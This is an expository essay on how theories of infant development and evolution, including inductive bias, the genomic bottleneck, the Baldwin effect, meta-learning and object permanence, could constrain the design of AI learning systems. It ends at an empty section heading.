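# Theories of human cognitive development and evolution as constraints on the design of artificial intelligence

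## What a theory of the human mind can constrain in a machine

Developmental psychology studies how children come to know things, such as that a hidden toy still exists or what a new word refers to. Evolutionary accounts of the mind describe the structure that natural selection gave the human brain before learning begins, and how culture builds on it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed from both since the 1950s. A human infant becomes a capable adult on a few years of ordinary experience, and a correct account of how that happens could help an engineer decide what to build into a machine and what to let it learn. To help with that decision, a psychological theory has to yield a constraint, meaning anything that narrows what a learner can learn or is likely to learn.

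### Turing's child machine

The proposal is about as old as the field. Alan Turing (1950) considered how to program a computer to pass for a person in written conversation. He thought the program would need at most about a billion binary digits, which sixty programmers could write in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience, so one could write a program that simulates a child's mind and then teach it. Turing hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because such a brain would be easy to program.

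Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so he proposed building one, teaching it, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. The experimenter has an advantage over evolution, because someone who traces the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Teaching would include rewards and punishments, but the teacher would also have to use language, because rewards and punishments carry little information. A child learning a poem through yes-or-no signals alone would need a great many of them.

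Turing left open whether the child machine should be as simple as possible or start with a complete system of logical inference. Elementary counting shows why every designer has to decide how much to build in.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Suppose a learner must find a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It has seen three cases: 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. What does 0 give? Most people would say 0, because the rule *f*(*x*) = *x* fits. So does this one:

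*f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11)

The added product is zero at all three observed points. If the arithmetic wraps round after 18, as a clock's does after 12, this cubic rule turns 0 into 9. The example comes from *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), which counts 19¹⁶ rules that fit the three observations. Exactly 19¹⁵ of these rules give each of the 19 possible answers, so the data provide no reason to prefer one answer over another.

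The choice between the two rules depends on the learner's prior, the degree of belief it gives each rule before seeing any data. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two rules after an observation are the prior odds multiplied by how much better one rule predicted what happened. Here both rules predicted every observation, so the odds don't change. A learner might split its belief equally between the 361 straight-line rules and the larger family of all 130,321 rules up to cubic, spreading each half evenly within its family. The rule *f*(*x*) = *x* then starts out 362 times as probable as the cubic rule. Nineteen of these rules fit the three observations, and the learner ends up about 95 per cent sure that 0 gives 0.

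A different prior reverses the result. Ebtekar and colleagues construct another family of 361 rules, all beginning *x*³ − 4*x*², which contains the cubic rule but not the straight-line one. When this family replaces the straight lines, the same calculation gives the answer 9 a probability of 95 per cent.

An inductive bias is a learner's preference for some generalisations over others that fit the same data equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) repeats the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the data. A learner cannot get its first bias from experience, because finding out which biases work is itself a learning problem and so already requires a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary creatures, each born with one fixed rule, which face a new number every day and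 die if their rule gets it wrong. If the population starts as an even sample of all possible rules, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. On their account, real evolution could make progress because its starting population was uneven, since simple mechanisms arise from chemistry more often than complicated ones. An engineer therefore has to give a learning machine some bias, and psychology describes the biases of one learner that succeeds in the actual world, the human mind.

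### Evolution, development and culture

The abilities of a human adult come from processes that run at very different speeds. Over many generations, natural selection shaped the genome, which influences the brain's layout, ways of learning and timetable of growth. The genome holds far too little information to specify every connection in the brain, a limit called the "genomic bottleneck". Development then adapts each brain to its surroundings within one lifetime. Culture passes on what other people have worked out, and because it is cumulative, it can hold knowledge that no one could have invented alone.

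Speech involves all of these. *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack, 2020) reports that newborns can tell speech from other sounds and prefer it. What they heard in the womb may have shaped this preference. Between six and twelve months, infants get better at distinguishing the sounds of the language around them and worse at distinguishing foreign ones. The words they later learn come from earlier speakers.

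Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe a machine version with two nested loops. A set of numbers φ acts as the genome and sets up a learner. In the inner loop, the learner changes through its own experience. At the end of its "life" a fitness function scores it, and the outer loop uses such scores to improve φ. This takes a lot of computation, because each life gives the outer loop only one data point, and a designer may need to simulate millions of lives. In practice, as Dupoux and colleagues point out, human researchers do most of the outer loop's work by trying out designs and publishing what helps, which is the role Turing gave to the experimenter. Culture doesn't fit neatly into either loop, because people acquire it during their lives but it builds up across generations. Present-day AI gets most of its culture from human-written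 text in its training data.

### How current systems learn

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs containing a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a measured error. In self-supervised learning the error comes from the data themselves: the program hides one part, such as the next word of a sentence or the next moment of a video, and the network has to predict it from the rest. Nobody has to label anything. In reinforcement learning the system acts, receives a reward and shifts towards actions that bring more of it. The usual aim is to maximise the expected value of

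*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Dupoux and colleagues see opposite weaknesses in the two methods. Learning by observation copes well with huge datasets but has trouble separating causes from correlations. Learning by action can discover new solutions, at the price of many trials and a carefully specified reward.

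A large language model learns first from examples and then by trial and error. Developers begin by training the network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. They usually then train it on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning, with rewards that may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. After that they freeze the weights and release the model. A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, can try it out, watch another child or listen to instructions, and switches between these without an engineer arranging the order.

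### Where a psychological finding can enter

Designers can apply a finding about children to a machine's starting state, training data, training schedule, objective or learning rule, or to the test of the finished system. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues drew five lessons from research on the first year of life, most of which fit one of these categories.

Their lesson that babies' processing is "guided and constrained from birth" concerns the starting state. Newborns prefer to look at patterns with more detail in the upper half, and within months this develops into a preference for faces. The designers of a comparable vision system made it sensitive to a single kind of event, in which a moving part of the image touches a stationary part and sets it moving. Starting from that sensitivity, the system learned from video to recognise hands and the direction of a person's gaze.

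Babies also learn from several senses at once, which bears on the choice of training data. People who were deaf for a time before receiving a cochlear implant combine sight and sound less well even after their hearing returns, so experiencing the two together seems to matter in itself. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues complained in 2020 that most networks still trained on one kind of input. That complaint applies less now, since leading models take in images as well as text.

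An infant's input follows a schedule, changing as its body develops. A newborn sees mainly what adults bring close, a crawling baby sees much of the floor, and a walking one can fetch distant objects. An engineer can likewise control the order of training examples, but a network that trains first on one category and then on another often loses the ability to recognize the first. Babies seem less prone to this loss.

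Infants also choose what to attend to, and they look longest at things of moderate complexity. Designers can build this kind of curiosity into a machine's objective as an intrinsic reward, which the learner generates for itself, for instance whenever its predictions improve. The remaining lesson, that babies learn from other people, applies to several parts of the design. A parent's demonstrations correspond to training data, the parent's choice of what to show next corresponds to the training schedule, and praise corresponds to reward.

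The 2022 journal version of the article has a shorter list. As TU Eindhoven's *Are babies the key to the next generation of artificial intelligence?* (2022) summarises it, machines will need in-built preferences, richer data and a developmental trajectory. These three do not include curiosity or teaching.

Psychology constrains engineers least in testing, because a test can show whether a machine has an ability regardless of how the machine acquired it. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) reports results from tasks adapted from experiments with children. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, came close to human performance at understanding intentions, a skill the paper dates to six or seven years of age. It failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which some children can do at three.

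Zaadnoordijk and colleagues concluded that infant learning casts doubt on the assumption that "the data will fix it". Their evidence about machines was weaker than their evidence about infants, because it consisted largely of separate successes on particular tasks. They also acknowledged that some lessons might help only with some problems.

### Nativism and empiricism

How much an engineer builds into a machine depends partly on which side they take in an older dispute about the human mind. Nativists hold that much specific knowledge is inborn, while empiricists hold that general learning from experience produces it. Both sides must assume that a learner starts with some bias, so they disagree about how specific the inherited structure is. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues distinguish a bias, which is part of the learning mechanism, from knowledge, which the mechanism takes as input. Researchers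 broadly accept that newborns have biases but still argue over what newborns know.

The nativist case rests on how early some abilities appear and how widely people share them. Psychologists use "core knowledge" to mean early, possibly innate systems that represent objects, agents, number and space. Luo and colleagues note that even very remote cultures share these abilities, and that the abilities appear too early to depend on language. They contrast children "growing up", who build complex skills on simple ones, with language models "scaling up", which can acquire complex skills without the simple ones. Yet they concede that core knowledge might develop early without being innate, and they propose teaching it to machines through large amounts of synthetic training data, an approach an empiricist could accept.

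Empiricists can point to the many things infants learn from regularities in their surroundings, including speech sounds, images and sequences of actions. In people born blind, the visual part of the brain can take on other work, which suggests that experience strongly influences what a brain region does. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget explained development largely through two general processes, fitting new experience into existing mental structures and rebuilding those structures when it does not fit. Within AI, the best-known statement on this side is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods able to use more computation eventually outperform methods that build in human ideas about space or objects. The history of image recognition supports this claim. Convolutional networks, which assume little more than that the same pattern can appear anywhere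 in a picture, replaced hand-designed visual features. Ebtekar and colleagues note that designs that assume even less have since largely replaced convolutional networks.

However, a machine's success at learning something does not settle whether children learn it or inherit it. If a network learns about objects from video, that network can acquire the knowledge from that video, but a child might still be born with it. Conversely, a machine may be able to learn what babies are born with if it gets more data than any baby receives. *Developmental Machine Learning*, a report by Rehg, Oudeyer and colleagues on a 2022 seminar of computer scientists and psychologists, also cautions that deep networks do not directly address the mechanisms of human learning.

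### Why the question is still live

AI already exceeds people at much expert work without developing as children do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The model had already helped to solve open mathematical problems. Researchers still look to infants for guidance, however. *DevAI*, a 2026 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, started from the premise that infants understand objects and people early and from limited experience, whereas machines usually need vast datasets.

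A trained model can learn at least some new tasks as fast as a person. On 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline. The difference between machines and people lies in how much data it takes to produce such a learner, and even there a child starts with what evolution has provided. Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing machines and children directly, for example by how many hours of exposure each needs to learn a language.

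Learning after release is a second difference. Dupoux and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". This is true of the models' weights but too strong for whole systems. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights kept lessons from feedback in an external memory. One agent, built on Mistral Large, succeeded 2.6 times as often as a version with a static store of documents. Longer sequences of work remain hard. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gave agents 120 series of five linked professional assignments, and the best system passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed 23.3 per cent of the series. An agent had to pass each assignment to reach the next, so these scores reflect both the difficulty of the work and any failure to learn from it.

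Machines are also less dependable on tasks that people find easy than their best results suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8 per cent. Human raters, answering once, got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, but they did not face this stricter test. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers.

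*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests only vision, using questions that three people had each answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 65.6 per cent of the questions when it had three tries at each, but only 27.5 per cent of those that involved counting. Su and colleagues had first removed the questions that models found easy, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a model misreads an ordinary picture. But the results show that a model able to help with open problems in mathematics can still miscount the objects in a photograph.

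## Structure inherited from evolution

A child begins learning with a brain that natural selection has already shaped. Evolution's contribution must pass from parent to child mostly through the genome, so the size of the genome limits what a child can inherit.

### The genomic bottleneck

DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters. Each base pair, a letter together with its partner on the opposite strand, therefore records one choice among four, which is two bits of information. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, so it can hold at most

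3.2 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.4 × 10⁹ bits,

or 0.8 gigabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by roughly 10¹⁴ connections called synapses. Recording where one synapse leads means picking out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. A full list of connections would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 580,000 times what the genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, used this calculation to argue that the genome cannot list the brain's connections. He put the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly too high for these figures. Cruder counts leave a large gap too. At only one bit per synapse, an estimate that *Lost in translation* treats as implausibly low, the brain would still need some 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

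A genome can be large enough to specify every connection in a small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome holds about 200 million bits, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. Consistent with this, worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

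The human genome must contain rules for growing connections rather than a list of them. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is very short, yet it can wire a grid of any size. Anatomy supports the idea that brains follow compact rules. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes et al., 2026) reviews the wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and concludes that a few blueprints describe most of it. Each blueprint specifies which types of cell connect to which, and the same blueprints recur across cortical regions and mammal species.

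The genome is too small to list the brain's connections individually, but knowledge could still be inherited, because a short rule can produce a circuit that does something quite specific. Nativists and empiricists can both accept this bottleneck and still disagree about what the rules produce.

### Zador's case for inherited wiring

Zador argued that most animal behaviour comes from rules in the genome for wiring the brain, not from clever learning. Spiders can hunt as soon as they are born, and a colt walks within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Even a very good learning method could not explain abilities that appear before an animal has anything to learn from.

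Selection favours innate abilities when the world is predictable. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to catch up. If both reach the same adult level, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the first month. Learning is more useful when conditions change too fast for genetic evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. The same brain structure often combines innate ability with learning. Young rats form a mental map the first time they leave the nest, which suggests that the ability to make maps is innate, although the content of each map depends on the place.

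Zador concluded that engineers should search for better wiring and architecture as well as better learning rules. He also suggested that the bottleneck might be useful in itself, because a genome too small to record details has to record general patterns, which are more likely to work in new situations. He noted that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so ours could have been larger. This is weak evidence, since much of a genome may have nothing to do with the brain.

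His examples are most persuasive for animals with short childhoods, and he acknowledged that humans spend unusually long learning. He also predicted that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities, but later progress has counted against this prediction. In 2019 he could write that artificial networks did not approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning. Large language models have since surpassed a four-year-old at both, though they do not much resemble a brain.

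### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested the bottleneck in artificial networks. They gave every neuron in a large network a binary label, ten digits long in the simplest case. A much smaller "genomic" network took the labels of two neurons as input and produced the strength of the connection between them. They ran it on every pair of neurons to generate all the large network's weights.

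They trained the two networks in alternation. The large network practised its task for a while, and the small one then learned to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could. Its imperfect copy became the large network's new starting point, and the cycle began again. For handwritten digits they repeated it 500 times. They described the aim as making the quantity

*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + γ*H*(*G*)

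as small as possible, where *G* is the small network, *E*₀ is the large network's error before it has learned anything, *H* measures the size of the small network, and γ sets how much size matters. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
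| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on each task. In the first row, fewer than 2,000 numbers generated the 636,010 numbers in a working network. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy before learning fell to chance, so the small network had encoded the arrangement of the connections as well as their typical size.

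Networks with generated weights started out more accurate, but from any given level of accuracy they improved at the same pace as networks that had been trained to that level from random weights.

Transfer to new tasks depended on what the tasks had in common. Weights generated for digits slightly slowed learning on clothing pictures, while transfer from photographs to house numbers worked much better. Copying a whole trained network cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, and the generated version did equally well with 92 times fewer parameters. The first layer responds to simple visual features. When it alone was transferred, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy in about 3.2 passes with generated weights and 4.8 with copied ones. Transferring the last two layers, which are specific to the original categories, was worse than training from scratch.

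Compression also changed what a simulated running animal learned. Networks were rewarded for the animal's forward speed, and those that started from random weights often made it tumble or glide on its back. Networks that started from weights passed through a bottleneck made it run normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%. This fits Zador's idea that a small genome discards tricks that work in only one setting, although the compression was only about fivefold.

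Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, found a related advantage in networks that had to remember strings of digits. When they trained all the connections between modules directly, the number of trained parameters grew with the length of the string. When they used a small generator to produce these connections instead, the number stayed almost constant. Networks with small modules were also more robust to random damage to their connections.

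These compression factors are far below the 580,000-fold gap between brain and genome. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledged that their training procedure also differs from biology. Each cycle writes what the large network has learned into its "genome", whereas animals do not pass on learned connections to their young. Learning can still influence inheritance indirectly.

### How learning can guide evolution

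In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, among others, proposed that abilities that ancestors had to learn could become innate in their descendants through ordinary natural selection. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated this "Baldwin effect" with a deliberately extreme example. Each organism has a network with 20 possible connections that is useful only if all 20 are right. A separate gene controls each connection and comes in three forms, or alleles. Allele 1 fixes the connection correctly, 0 fixes it incorrectly, and ? leaves it for the organism to set during its life. The organism learns by trying random settings for these open connections until it finds the right combination.

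Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the details. The population has 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 learning trials. At the start a quarter of the alleles are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are ?. An organism that succeeds on trial *i* has fitness

*F* = 1 + 19(1000 − *i*)/1000.

An organism with all 20 connections correct at birth needs no trials and scores 20, while one that never succeeds scores 1. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents, and each child combines genes from two parents. The child inherits the ? alleles unchanged, without the settings its parents discovered.

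Without the ? allele, there are 2²⁰ possible organisms, about a million, and only one of them scores above 1. An organism with 19 correct connections scores the same as an organism with none, so selection can't favor organisms that are closer to the solution, and evolution can only search at random.

Learning turns this isolated peak into a slope. An organism with ten correct alleles and ten ? alleles has 1,024 possible switch settings. It has about a 62 per cent chance of finding the right one in 1,000 trials, and its expected fitness is 7.9. With five ? alleles there are only 32 settings, so the organism usually finds the right one early, and its expected fitness rises to 19.4. Replacing a ? with a 1 therefore tends to bring more offspring, even though the network is still incomplete at birth. Hinton and Nowlan compared the process to looking for a needle in a haystack while someone tells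 you when you are getting close. In the starting population, about three organisms in a thousand have no 0 allele and can therefore learn the right setting, which is enough for selection to begin.

Their simulated population quickly lost its incorrect alleles but kept many ? alleles, while evolution without learning never solved the problem. An organism with one ? has an expected fitness of 19.96, against 20 for a perfect one, so selection barely favors replacing the last ?. Harvey showed that the first successful organism leaves so many descendants that its particular ? alleles spread with it, and random variation can fix them in the whole population. In 19 of his 20 runs, every organism ended up with ? at one or more of the same positions.

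Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, objected that the 1987 runs had shown only that selection favours the ability to learn. They argued that a demonstration of the Baldwin effect requires the correct alleles to replace the ? alleles completely. When they ran the simulation until every organism was identical, complete replacement occurred in 16.7 per cent of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimated the chance without learning at about one in ten million. The Baldwin effect therefore does occur in this model, and learning makes complete replacement far more likely, although most runs do not reach it.

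Too much learning can hinder the evolution of innate abilities. Fontanari and Santos found that 1,000 trials was well above the best number for making the ability innate, because when learning is easy, individuals with good genes do almost as well as those with perfect ones. Keesing and Stork had found the same pattern in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (1990), where networks that learned to recognise images evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning. The help that learning gives evolution also matters only where evolution would otherwise lack a gradual path. Hinton and Nowlan conceded that biologists who think such paths are common would find it of little interest.

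### Learning to learn, and what it costs

Two formulas describe the nested loops of learning and evolution. Let φ again be what a learner inherits, and let τ be a task or environment drawn from those it might face. In the inner loop, experience of the task turns φ into a trained network θ:

θ = Learn(φ, τ)

The outer loop looks for the inheritance that gives the best result after learning, averaged over tasks:

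φ* = the φ that maximises the average over τ of Fitness(Learn(φ, τ), τ)

Machine-learning researchers call the deliberate use of this scheme meta-learning, or learning to learn. The inheritance φ can be a set of starting weights, an architecture or a learning rule.

The outer loop's results depend on when it measures fitness. Shuvaev and colleagues minimised error before learning and got networks that started well and learned at the usual pace. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, measured fitness after learning and got networks that did not start well but learned faster than usual. They briefly trained each network in a population, scored it, and chose the best as parents. The children received their parents' weights from before training, with random changes, so nothing learned passed to the next generation.

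After 2,000 generations of this evolution, networks were no better than untrained ones at balancing a pole. They kept it up for about five time steps, while a trained network managed the maximum of 1,000. Their choices of left or right nevertheless agreed with those of trained networks more often than chance would predict. The clearest result came from a second task, learning the attributes of various plants and animals. A network starting from random weights needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy. A network evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148, even though evolution had not reduced the error before training.

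This is good evidence that a head start and an ability to learn fast are separate, and that an engineer can select for either. It is weaker evidence about general learning ability, since the networks evolved and learned on the same small task. They also inherited every weight in the network, with no bottleneck.

The tenfold gain also took a lot of computation, because each of the 4,000 generations involved training a whole population of networks. Any such outer loop yields only one fitness score per life, so the computation adds up quickly. A search through 1,000 generations of 1,000 learners needs a million complete training runs, or about 2,700 machine-years if each run takes a day on one machine. Researchers also cannot tell from a single score which part of the inheritance was responsible for it.

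In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning reduces the number of organisms needed to produce a highly fit one but increases the number of trials. In Harvey's runs, highly fit organisms typically appeared between generations 5 and 15, after 5,000 to 15,000 births, while a random search would need about a million. But almost every early organism carries a 0 somewhere and uses up all its trials without success, so those generations involve roughly 5 to 15 million trials. Animals benefit from this tradeoff because trying something out takes far fewer resources than growing a body, but an engineer who has to simulate every trial doesn't have that advantage.

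One way to reduce the cost is to replace selection with calculation. Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, treats the starting weights as φ and works out how each of them affected the result of learning. With a single step of learning, the two loops are

θ = φ − α × (gradient of the training error at φ)

φ ← φ − β × (gradient, with respect to φ, of θ's error on new examples)

where a gradient gives the direction in which an error rises fastest, and α and β set the size of the steps. Each short life now provides a direction of improvement for every starting weight instead of one score for all of them.

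### Giving a network a bias towards simple languages

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used MAML to give a neural network a chosen inductive bias. They wanted to combine the strengths of Bayesian models and neural networks. A Bayesian model with a strong prior can learn a grammatical pattern from ten examples or fewer but becomes unmanageable on a large body of real text. A neural network handles real text well but needs many examples.

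They began with a Bayesian model that builds artificial languages from simple operations, such as joining symbols or repeating them, and gives higher probability to languages with short definitions. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. English has a similar pattern in "under the vase on the table in the library", which repeats a preposition followed by a noun phrase. In each of 25,000 episodes, they drew a language from the model, trained a copy of the network on some of its strings, and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network so that its next copy would learn better.

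They then tried the network on 56 artificial languages. It learned them from about as few examples as an earlier Bayesian learner, while a network with the same architecture but random starting weights needed roughly ten times as many. Their network took at most five minutes per language, whereas the Bayesian learner took up to seven days. It could also learn from 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents had spoken to their children, too much for the Bayesian learner to process. In a 2023 preprint of the work, McCoy and Griffiths reported that their network beat a standard one on recursion, in which a phrase contains another of the same kind, and on priming, the tendency to reuse a recent sentence structure. They used meta-learning purely as a tool and did not claim that people acquire their biases this way.

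Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors*, dispute that the network received a prior at all. A Bayesian learner that looks for the single best hypothesis *h* minimises

−log P(data | *h*) − log P(*h*),

and the second term, the prior, continues to count against complicated hypotheses however long learning lasts. McCoy and Griffiths' network minimises only the first term. It starts in a good place, but nothing in its objective keeps it there. They had also limited training on each language to between 6 and 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues extended this to 55, the network increasingly memorised its examples and got worse at predicting new strings.

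They also criticised the original measure of success, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings in a language. For the language whose strings have some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, the network got a perfect score on that measure after 1,000 examples, the longest of which had 16 As. It placed the end of the string correctly up to 38 As but failed at every greater length. With 100,000 examples it reached only 45 As, while a learner that has found the rule can handle any number.

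The criticism of the word "prior" is convincing, but it does less to undermine the practical result. A network that has seen 16 As and can count to 38 has generalised, if imperfectly, and a good starting point did make early learning much faster on McCoy and Griffiths's measure. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) offer a plausible explanation in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*. They found that meta-training on a single language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000, provided that the language led the network to develop a useful mechanism such as a counter. On this account, the network inherited mechanisms of this kind rather than a general preference for simplicity.

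### Does pretraining play the part of evolution?

Developers of large language models rarely run an explicit outer loop, but people often compare pretraining, the first stage of training on text, to evolution. Zador made a similar comparison in 2019, proposing that "supervised evolution" describes the training of artificial networks about as well as "supervised learning" does. Such training has to extract both the regularities that animals inherit and those they learn themselves.

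Pretraining divides the work of learning much as evolution does. Both processes use far more data than one individual could encounter, and both produce a starting state from which later learning is quick. A network also learns something about how to learn during pretraining, because it predicts a long document better if it adapts to the earlier parts.

The analogy between pretraining and evolution fails in how the inheritance is passed on. Adapting a pretrained model usually begins with a copy of all its weights, while an animal inherits only the rules that fit in its genome. This difference may matter less than it seems, since in the house-number experiment a starting point with 92 times fewer numbers worked as well as the full copy. Pretraining also corrects the weights after every batch of predictions, whereas natural selection acts on how many offspring an organism leaves, so a developer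 can pretrain a model in months without simulating millions of lives.

Evolution and pretraining differ most in what they pass on. Human-written text carries culture, such as languages, proofs and recipes, none of which is in the genome. Pretraining therefore covers much of what a child gets from upbringing and schooling, along with part of what evolution provides.

A fair comparison between the data that a model needs and the data that a child needs has to account for what the child inherits. The genomic bottleneck limits how much that can be, because the child's genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. However, selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce that information.

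## What infants know about objects and how machines learn it

Even a compact genome could carry rules for building a system that divides the world into objects. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke holds that human infants have such a system. In her theory, it is one of the core knowledge systems, which evolved long ago and which humans seem to share in part with other animals.

The object system works by a few general principles. An object holds together as it moves, follows a continuous path, goes on existing when nobody can see it, and can't pass through another solid object. A child still has to learn about particular things, such as cups or rabbits, but the principles narrow what the child will learn because they rule out in advance a world in which things vanish and reappear.

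Piaget had concluded the opposite, that for infants younger than about nine months a hidden object no longer exists. He had noticed that they do not lift a cloth to get a toy they have just seen covered, although they can lift cloths and grasp toys. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, suggested instead that infants of that age may be unable to combine an action on the cloth with a second action on the toy, so a fairer test would only require them to look.

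### The drawbridge experiment

Their method became known as violation of expectation. A researcher shows an infant two similar events, one of which breaks a physical principle, and measures how long the infant looks at each. The method assumes that infants look longer at what is new or surprising.

The best-known version is Baillargeon's (1987) *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*. She tested 24 infants of about four and a half months. Each infant first watched a screen, hinged to the floor, swing back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge, usually until the infant's looking time had fallen by half. For 12 of the infants, the experimenters then stood a box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen stopped after 112 degrees, where it would meet the box, and swung back. In the impossible event, an experimenter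 secretly lowered the box out of the way, the screen rotated through the full 180 degrees, and the box was back in place when the screen came down.

By this point the full rotation was familiar and the short one was new, so an infant who had forgotten the box should have looked longer at the short one. Instead, the infants looked for an average of 29.2 seconds at the full rotation, which was impossible with the box in the way, and 17.7 seconds at the short one, which was possible. The other 12 infants saw the same two rotations with no box and looked at them about equally, for 15.1 and 16.2 seconds, so the full rotation was not more interesting in itself.

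Infants aged about three and a half to four months showed no overall difference in how long they looked at the two events. Baillargeon then noticed that those who had quickly lost interest in the moving screen behaved like the older infants. They looked at the impossible event for 23.8 seconds and the possible one for 14.7, while the slower infants showed no such pattern. She found the same split in another 24 infants, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose by chance from dividing the first group after seeing its results.

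### Two other explanations

In this experiment the impossible event was also the familiar one. Infants who are not yet bored with something sometimes prefer it to something new, and that alone could make them look longer at the full rotation. *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling, 2000) tested this possibility by varying what infants got used to before the test. Some of the 36 infants first watched the screen rotate with no block present, some watched it stop at a block, and some watched it apparently pass through one. All then saw the same test events. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity explained the looking times.

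Baillargeon's control group counts against a simple version of this explanation, since those infants had seen the full rotation just as often and did not prefer it. But adding a box makes the whole scene less familiar, which might change what infants prefer to look at. Across both groups, infants who saw the full rotation first also looked longer at it, while those who saw the short one first looked at both about equally. The drawbridge experiment is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the case for early object knowledge depends on infants responding the same way to quite different events. At two and a half months, for instance, they look longer when an object goes behind one pillar and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them.

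Another explanation is that the infants did expect the box to stop the screen, but had learned to expect this. Baillargeon suggested that infants might start with a learning mechanism that needs only a few observations, such as seeing their own hands pass in front of objects and behind them. She wrote that her results could not show whether this idea or Spelke's was right. Engineers face a similar choice between building a concept of objects into a machine and letting the machine learn it.

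### Building objects in

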